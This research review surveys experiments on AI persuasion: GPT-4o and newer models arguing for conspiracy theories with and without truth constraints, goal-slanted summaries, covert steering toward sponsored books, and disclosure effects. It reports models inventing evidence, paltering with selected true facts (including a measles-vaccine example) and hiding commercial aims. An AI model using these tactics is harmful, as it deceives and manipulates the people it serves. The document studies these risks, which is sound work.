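The AI systems in most of these experiments could make false claims, and they tended to become less accurate as they became more persuasive. The experiments therefore don't show how much a persuader could achieve with accurate claims alone. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). They had AI models argue for and against conspiracy theories, and in one experiment they required the models to keep to accurate claims.

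Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they weren't sure about and rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that it was true. Costello and colleagues kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, so that they could test persuasion in both directions on similar people. An AI then argued either for or against the theory in a text conversation, and participants rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

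The first three experiments used GPT-4o. One used a version that researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards, and another used the standard version. In both, the model was allowed to invent evidence. In the third, the standard version had to use "accurate and truthful arguments" at all times.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
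|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | 4.55 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When GPT-4o did not have to keep to accurate claims, it raised belief in the theory when arguing for it about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, and the standard version argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. When GPT-4o had to keep to accurate claims, the rise in belief was about 60% smaller, while the fall hardly changed.

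Participants in the first two experiments gave no sign of noticing when the AI was misleading them. In the first, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it argued for the theory and 3.84 when it argued against. But very large changes of mind were more common toward the truth. When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favor.

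The effect of the constraint is less certain than the table suggests, because the estimate comes from comparing separate experiments. Participants in the constrained experiment averaged 48 years old, about eleven years younger than those in the other two, though age had no reliable link to how much people's beliefs changed. The first version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, described all three experiments as preregistered, meaning that the researchers had recorded their plans in advance. The later version treats the constrained experiment's results as exploratory because that experiment had no separate registration.

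### Why the constrained AI persuaded less

In 14.8% of conversations, the constrained model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. Costello and colleagues reviewed 60 of these conversations and found that the model had often started by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in such cases, which lowered the average. When the constrained model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64% of the standard model's effect.

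By a rough calculation, weaker persuasion explains more than half of the loss, although Costello and colleagues put more emphasis on the conversations in which the model changed sides or held back. If the model had argued for the theory every time and raised belief by 7.6 points, the average would have been 4.3 points below the standard model's 11.9. The actual drop was about 7.4 points, so those conversations account for the other 3.

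A persuader determined to mislead wouldn't change sides, so the 64% figure is a better guide to what such a persuader could do. It may be too high, because the model probably abandoned the theories with the fewest true facts in their favour, leaving the easier conversations.

But the figure may also be too low, because the model was told to aim for logical as well as factual accuracy while being persuasive. A model that followed this instruction closely would avoid paltering as well as false claims. In the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations, belief still rose by 11.5 points, almost as much as in its conversations overall. These conversations may have been about theories with better evidence, but they still suggest that the constrained model lost some persuasiveness by becoming more cautious, as well as by giving up false claims.

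Costello and colleagues think the constrained model raised belief mainly by paltering, for example by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context and putting true claims side by side so that they implied something false. The American government has carried out secret experiments on its own citizens, for instance, and a persuader can cite them in support of an unrelated theory using only statements that would pass a fact-check.

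The constrained model still made some false claims. An AI fact-checker with web access scored each claim from 0 to 100, and 5.9% of the model's claims in support of the theories scored below 40, which counted as false. With about a dozen checkable claims per conversation, that is less than one false claim per conversation on average. But a single striking false claim can matter more than all the accurate ones around it, so some of the 4.55-point rise may have come from false claims.

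A persuader who tells only the truth could move people by more than 4.55 points. The study imposed the constraint through a single instruction to a model from August 2024, and the conversations typically lasted about five minutes. Nobody had trained the model to find the true facts that would persuade a particular person, or to choose the best of many drafts. But the participants were already undecided, and someone who firmly rejected a theory would probably have been harder to persuade.

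### Newer models with permission to lie

The fourth experiment gave 1,272 people conversations with one of four newer models. The models had their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
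| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Three of the models raised belief more than GPT-4o had. They also wrote roughly 2,600 words per conversation, about twice as much as the standard GPT-4o. Claude raised belief at least as much as Grok and Gemini, although it made false claims only about half as often. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of accuracy, but it gives no sign that the most persuasive model makes the most false claims.

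GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory despite its instructions, and sometimes refused outright, so a developer can build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse. But the model's resistance doesn't make people any harder to persuade, and someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can use a different model.

Costello and colleagues also combined all four experiments to estimate how far the AI could move different people, measured as the gap between a person's expected belief after hearing the AI argue for the theory and after hearing it argue against. The gap averaged 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable, so here too a persuader would gain from choosing its listeners. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to move. Political views made no reliable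 difference.

### Correcting the belief afterwards

Everyone who had heard the AI argue for a theory then had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the first. One participant was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation, which was with the standard version of GPT-4o, and fell to 10% after the correction.

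The correction lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving people in both experiments believing the theory less than they had at the start. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the AI argue against a theory also had a second conversation, and their belief stayed lower afterward. This kind of correction therefore doesn't simply undo the effect of the earlier conversation.

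These were very favourable conditions for a correction. It came minutes after the misleading conversation, and participants had just read a warning that they had probably heard false claims. The correcting AI could also read the whole earlier conversation and the instructions behind it. In ordinary life, a misled person may never learn that she needs a correction, and any correction may come from someone who doesn't know what she heard.

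Truthful selection would also be harder to correct in this way. The correcting AI's task was to find false claims and rebut them, but a persuader who kept to the truth would make none. A useful correction would have to supply the facts the persuader left out, and whoever wrote it would have to know them.

### Willingness to share

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish a post opposing it rose by 22.2. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. Claude and Grok increased the share who would publish a supporting post by 8.8 and 8.5 points, and Gemini by about 4, but all three increases could be due to chance.

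The difference is surprising because these three models changed private belief by similar amounts in both directions. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. The posts were imaginary, so nobody's reputation was at stake. If the result holds for real posts, a persuader would find it easier to convince people of a false belief than to get them to spread it.

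### When the question has a right answer

Other experiments let persuaders say anything and compare how well they argue for true and false conclusions. These experiments can't measure the effect of requiring accurate claims, but they can show whether true conclusions are easier to defend.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports fuller results from the quiz in which persuaders argued for right or wrong answers. The first experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders, and a follow-up with partly different questions used DeepSeek v3.

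| Persuader | Right answers with no persuader | When persuader argued for the right answer | When persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude had no clear advantage when it argued for right answers. It raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for them and lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones, but most people already knew the right answer, so there was less room for improvement. The two effects were about the same size when measured in odds. Claude roughly doubled the odds of a right answer when it argued for one and roughly halved them when it argued against.

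As the quiz went on, people learned to follow Claude's wrong advice less often, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their response to its right advice stayed about the same. Liu and colleagues also found that after people had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. A persuader that made only accurate claims would still lose trust in this way if it argued for conclusions its listeners knew were wrong.

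Arguing for the truth seems to help persuaders more when listeners know enough to resist. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and found a clear advantage for true answers only among people who were already very confident. In their last experiment, participants began about 90% sure of their answers. Human advisers changed participants' minds 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5's figures were 78% and 63%, a difference that could be due to chance.

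In another of their experiments, some participants discussed each question with an AI and others only saw a one-line hint naming an answer. Among participants who never learned whether they had been right, the AI won agreement 81% of the time for right answers and 48% for wrong ones in the early conversations. The hints worked no better for right answers (25%) than for wrong ones (32%). The advantage of right answers therefore seems to have come from the discussion and not from their sounding more plausible. Sperber and Mercier's theory of reasoning would predict this, since a listener can check each step of an argument about physics but can't do the same with a claim about what officials said at a secret meeting. However, Jones and colleagues found no such gap on the first question, and they hadn't planned this comparison.

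### Order, wording and headlines

A persuader who must keep to accurate claims can still choose their order and tone. In the JANUS experiments, the language models usually included all six facts in a summary, but an institution's goal changed the order and wording. When two facts favoured opposite sides, the goal made the favourable one about 11 percentage points more likely to come first. Giannouris and colleagues also scored the wording of each fact as 1 if it favoured the goal, −1 if it went against the goal and 0 if neutral. On average, the goal raised this score by 0.2, as if one neutral statement in five had become favourable. The effects were largest in scenarios about media, workplaces and finance, and close to zero for law.

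In one scenario, a family was considering a health insurance plan that covered treatment outside its network only in listed emergencies. The neutral summary warned that the plan could make the family's costs unpredictable. A model whose goal was to increase enrolment described the same restriction as an "emergency safety net". It also claimed that the restriction kept premiums low, which none of the six facts supported. A model that starts by slanting true facts can therefore go on to invent new ones.

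Giannouris and colleagues checked whether the most slanted summaries would strike readers as misleading. Two people compared 50 pairs of summaries with all the facts in front of them, without knowing which summary in each pair was written with a goal. In the pairs with the strongest measured slant, they judged the summary written with a goal to be more flattering than the facts warranted 56% of the time, compared with 14% in the pairs with the weakest slant. Ordinary readers would have only one summary and no list of facts to compare it with. The check didn't measure whether the slant changed anyone's decision.

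*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) gives population-level evidence, using 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines from the first three months of the American rollout in 2021. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the researchers first showed 130 headlines to thousands of people and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of every other headline, then combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

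Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did the most harm per view, but they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. Allen and colleagues estimated that unflagged stories casting doubt on the vaccine reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much in total as the flagged stories did, because they reached far more people. The most viewed link was a well-regarded newspaper's story about a doctor who died two weeks after receiving the vaccine. Its headline suggested that the vaccine was to blame, although the article said that the cause of death was uncertain. The story received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together.

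Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* describes the unflagged stories as factual, but the absence of a flag doesn't prove that every claim in them was accurate. The total is also a prediction from people's stated intentions, not a count of people who refused the vaccine. Still, the study shows how a persuader who must keep to accurate claims could lose very little influence overall. If accuracy helps a story get past moderators and into respected newspapers, the extra readers can more than make up for a smaller effect on each one. This can happen without anyone planning it, since the newspapers were presumably looking for readers and not trying to discourage vaccination.

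### False beliefs, open disputes and questions of value

Having to tell the truth should hinder a persuader more when their conclusion is false. In the GPT-4o experiments, this requirement reduced the AI's effect by about 7 points when the AI argued for the conspiracy theories, nearly all of which were false. When the AI argued against them, the reduction was about 2 points, which could be due to chance.

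A false claim may have many true facts in its favour, but they tend to be weak evidence. Suppose each one multiplies a trusting listener's odds that the claim is true by 1.5, while a liar can invent a document that multiplies them by 10. A persuader limited to true facts would need six of them to match that one document. This is a serious handicap in a five-minute conversation. It matters much less to an adviser who talks with the same person every day, as long as the listener doesn't become suspicious and the facts don't run out.

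In an open dispute, both sides usually have strong facts, so lying should help less. The 77,000-person study gives some support for this, since the model Hackenburg and colleagues told to invent information was no more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the study was a weak test of how much lying could help.

Questions of value leave a truthful persuader even more freedom. Whether a country should admit more immigrants depends partly on facts about wages and public services, but also on how much someone cares about newcomers compared with existing residents. A persuader can give accurate facts about the considerations that help its side and omit the others. A fact-check could not show that it had given any of them the wrong weight.

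AI models already treat opposing political subjects unevenly, without openly arguing for a side. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests about such subjects. When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed many harms and attributed them to the religion and its institutions. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a general attack and attributed the harms to particular laws and movements. Another AI scored how evenly each model framed such pairs. The leading models scored between 25% and 47%, where 100% means no noticeable slant. Training a small model to treat both sides alike raised its score from 21% to 62%. Phan and colleagues measured only the text, so their results don't show how much the slant changes readers' opinions.

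None of these experiments applied the same truth constraint to false claims, open disputes and questions of value, so the size of the difference is unknown. A persuader can also move from one kind of question to another. For example, he can try to persuade a mother to refuse a measles vaccine for her child without claiming that the vaccine is dangerous. He can tell her, accurately, that most children recover from measles and that the vaccine sometimes causes a fever, then ask how she would feel if the injection she chose made her child ill.

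## Whether human checks work on AI advisers

If a persuader makes only accurate claims, listeners can find little wrong with the message, so they have to rely more on judging the source. People developed their ways of judging sources by dealing with other people, and these may work less well on an AI adviser.

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, offers a hypothesis about why human checks may fail on AI advisers. A person who talks fluently about a difficult subject has usually thought about it. Someone who is patient with a stranger's problem gives up time she could have spent elsewhere, and an adviser who gains nothing from her advice has no obvious reason to slant it. A language model easily produces fluent, friendly text whether or not its answer is right. Maynard calls such qualities "honest non-signals", since the model's fluency is real but gives the listener much less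 information than a person's would.

People already discount some claims that take little effort to make, such as an advertiser's boast that a product is the best. Maynard argues that they are less likely to discount an AI's answer because it looks like the result of hard work, it responds to their own question, and they see no motive behind it.

But a company that runs an AI may have a motive even if the AI has none. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Such a company has interests and a reputation at stake, and users could weigh both if they thought to. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it argues that a language model gives people no speaker with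 interests to weigh or a reputation at stake, leaving source vigilance "unemployed."

The style of AI advice may make people less likely to think of checking it. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated everyday conversations with five AI models and compared their replies with popular Reddit comments on the same topics. Almost every AI reply used at least one item from a list of persuasive techniques, compared with 63% of the human comments. The list is broad, however, and includes giving a logical reason, which appeared in 69% of the AI replies and 23% of the human comments. Humans used negative emotion more, and only humans made threats. Readers probably find these easier to recognise as pressure than a well-chosen reason.

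Maynard's hypothesis leads to several predictions:

- People will find AI text more credible because it is fluent, whether or not it is accurate, and less credible if it hedges.
- They will notice when a person is agreeing just to please them more often than when an AI is.
- They will be more careful when someone has warned them, when the stakes are high, when they know the subject or compare sources, and when they get clear feedback about the AI's errors.
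- Sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others, because they use AI more, trust themselves to spot its mistakes and are good at justifying what they already believe. Maynard labels this one a speculation.

### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

Jones and colleagues ran the most direct test of feedback. Each participant answered 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, a "helpful" adviser was always right and an "unhelpful" one was always wrong. Some experiments also included an adviser that was right half the time. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, which showed how far people would follow it given its record.

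The first three experiments kept 123, 128 and 420 participants, mostly psychology students, and used GPT-4.5 as the adviser. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer on the last question. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before the discussion.

| Experiment | Average confidence in own answer | Saw correct answers after each discussion | Followed the helpful adviser | Followed the unhelpful adviser |
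|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | 23 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | 95 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | 95 | No | 38% | 48% |

The third experiment is the strongest test, because it assigned feedback at random and the adviser always argued against a correct answer that the participant felt sure of. Each figure comes from only about 50 people, since half the participants saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, so without feedback, being wrong four times in a row did not detectably reduce the adviser's influence.

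Feedback also made people more likely to be misled by the helpful adviser. Its last answer was false, yet people followed it 67% of the time when they knew its earlier answers had been right, compared with 38% when they had never seen the correct answers. A persuader who tells only the truth could build up the same kind of record.

Participants noticed some of the errors. In the second experiment, they rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often than the helpful one, yet they relied on both equally. Even people who saw the correct answers couldn't tell whether an adviser was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them. In the first experiment, they rated these two explanations for the unhelpful adviser's errors at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. Someone who can't tell incompetence from bad intent may keep trusting a hostile adviser on subjects it seems to know well.

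The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The final sample had 386 people, and the 263 who received advice all saw the correct answers. Across the five discussions, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with humans 65%. On the last question, an AI that had always been right persuaded people 90% of the time, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

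This looks like the excessive trust that Maynard describes, but people may have trusted the AI more because it argued better, not because they misread its fluency or warmth. The human advisers often knew little about the question, so their explanations may have been unconvincing even when they were right. The AI's messages were also about four times as long.

Prior knowledge helped people resist the AI, which is why true answers had an advantage only among people who were already very confident. Combining their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that the AI overturned correct beliefs 82% of the time when people's confidence was 50, but 60% of the time when it was 90. Over the same range, its success against mistaken beliefs fell only from 83% to 77%. Unfortunately, prior knowledge offers less protection in practice because people tend to ask an AI about things they don't already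 know.

The results give little support to the idea that sophisticated users are more vulnerable. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were neither easier nor harder to persuade overall.

Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and each used the adviser in a single session, so people with more to lose might be more careful. The advisers were also free to lie, and only 1.4% of the conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about paltering.

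### Moral advice from an adviser with a bad record

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found no sign that an adviser's reliability matters more in moral dilemmas, although it ought to, because they give the listener fewer facts to check. The study used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 after finding that it would sell for $300 online.

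In the first study, 189 people in Britain read advice written by GPT-4o. Some believed ChatGPT had written it, and others believed a philosopher had. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but moved towards the advice about equally in both cases. This fits Maynard's idea that people respond to an AI's words as they would to a person's. It also fits the simpler explanation that people respond to the text and pay little attention to who wrote it.

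In the second study, 490 people first asked an "AdviceAI" for help with problems of their choice. One version gave sensible answers. The other gave absurd ones, such as telling someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the absurd advice at −33 and the sensible advice at 38. Both versions then gave the same reasonable-sounding advice about a dilemma. People's answers changed by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale, and whether the adviser's earlier answers had been sensible or absurd made no detectable difference.

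In the third study, with 663 people, AdviceAI recommended the selfish option and gave either good reasons, no reasons or ridiculous ones, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, while ridiculous reasons moved people about 7 points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether each piece of advice seems good enough, and defer to it if they see nothing obviously wrong.

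That conclusion may go too far. The version without reasons repeated the details of the dilemma, including the higher offer, so it reminded readers of the main argument for being selfish. In the conversations about conspiracy theories, an AI that could not use evidence or reasoning lost most of its effect. People may defer more easily on a small imaginary dilemma than on a factual question they already have a view on. But if they do mainly check whether advice is absurd, advice made of selected true statements will usually pass.

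Distrust of AI seems to affect what people say about an adviser more than how far they follow its advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI, but tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice. Distrust does affect some choices. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people who had seen how good the AI's advice was preferred it in 47% of dilemmas when they knew the source and 54% when they didn't.

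### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

An AI can also influence a choice by leaving out information about the alternatives. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and told them they would receive it. As participants browsed, the system marked a random fifth of the books it displayed as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked with one of five leading AI models.

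| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

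To calculate the accuracy figure, each participant was scored on the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, and the scores were averaged. Anyone who noticed nothing scored zero. Even when the AI made no effort to hide its persuasion, only 22% of people reported any bias. The warning and labels made people better at identifying sponsored books, but the drop in how often they chose those books, from 61.2% to 55.5%, could be due to chance.

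The AI often embellished its descriptions but seldom invented facts outright. It praised nearly every sponsored book. Its caveats about other books and its flat, brief descriptions of them best predicted its success. A persuader could use both tactics while making only true statements. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the choices.

The sponsored books were also a random selection, so on average they were as good as the rest, and a reader without a strong preference lost little by following the AI's suggestion. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, between 30% and 39% of people kept the book, with no reliable difference between the versions. Once people learned about the promotion, the share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points in the three versions where the AI tried to persuade them. The experiment shows that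 people often miss this kind of steering, but it doesn't show that an AI could lead them into purchases they would seriously regret.

A company might ask an AI to recommend something that costs the user more. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models, when gently instructed to favour a sponsored flight, recommended it at about twice the price. It reports that a user can defeat such recommendations in twelve models with a short request for a table. A table may help because it makes the AI put the same details for every option side by side, but a user who doesn't suspect a problem has no particular reason to ask for one.

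### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this disclosure protects people from persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 policies while hiding its goal.

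| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying it as AI | 13.1 |
| The same label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no difference, probably because 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. People who saw the instructions learned something new, including which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and that it had orders to conceal its goal. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

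Labelling text as AI-written could backfire if it taught people to distrust whatever sounds like a machine. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), people recognised accurate AI-written health information as AI-written 69.7% of the time, but pseudoscience only 48.5%. Someone who rejected everything that seemed AI-written would therefore reject more of the accurate text than of the pseudoscience.

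Disclosing the aim doesn't always have such a large effect. It made little difference in the bookshop, and people who knew that an AI was trying to talk them out of a conspiracy theory still changed their minds. A "Sponsored" label shows that somebody paid, but not that the AI will disparage the alternatives, whereas the policy chatbot's instructions showed an intention to deceive. People may also mind less about an AI that openly tries to correct an error. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed everything together, so their experiment can't show which part made people more careful.

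Such a disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot, and people may notice disclosures less once they have seen many. A disclosure gives people a reason to trust the chatbot less, but they still can't tell from it which facts are missing.

### Learning to be suspicious of AI

People do judge AI as a source. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes transcripts in which people resisted an AI's attempts to debunk conspiracy theories because they thought it was naive. One person told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". This is source vigilance, though here it may have protected a false belief.

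These opinions can change with experience. Maynard points out that people learned to be sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, and might learn to judge AI in the same way. Costello and colleagues' finding that frequent AI users were harder to persuade could be an early sign of this, but frequent users may differ from other people in other ways. The finding also combines persuasion towards and away from conspiracy theories, so it doesn't show that these users had become better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

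To learn whom to trust, people have to find out who was wrong, and Jones and colleagues explain why AI users seldom do. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and they depend on much besides the advice. A historical or political question may never be settled. Someone who selects true statements also avoids a liar's risk of being caught in a false one. If an AI recommends a sponsored novel and the reader enjoys it, she won't find out that the AI played down another book she would have liked more.

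She could still learn whether the AI was steering her by seeing whose interests its advice served. Suppose the bookshop revealed after each choice whether the book was sponsored. She would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time with an impartial AI and about 61% of the time with a persuasive one. If she began with a 10% suspicion that the AI was steering her, three sponsored choices in a row would raise it to 76%. This check would work even if everything the AI said were true, but she would need to know which books the shop wanted to sell.

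Outsiders can gather evidence of slant more easily than a single customer can. Salvi and colleagues found slant by comparing how an AI described sponsored books and other books across many conversations. Regulators and journalists could make similar comparisons and warn people who hadn't noticed it. This would work less well against an adviser that was trying to steer one person in particular, because its conversations with everyone else might show no slant.
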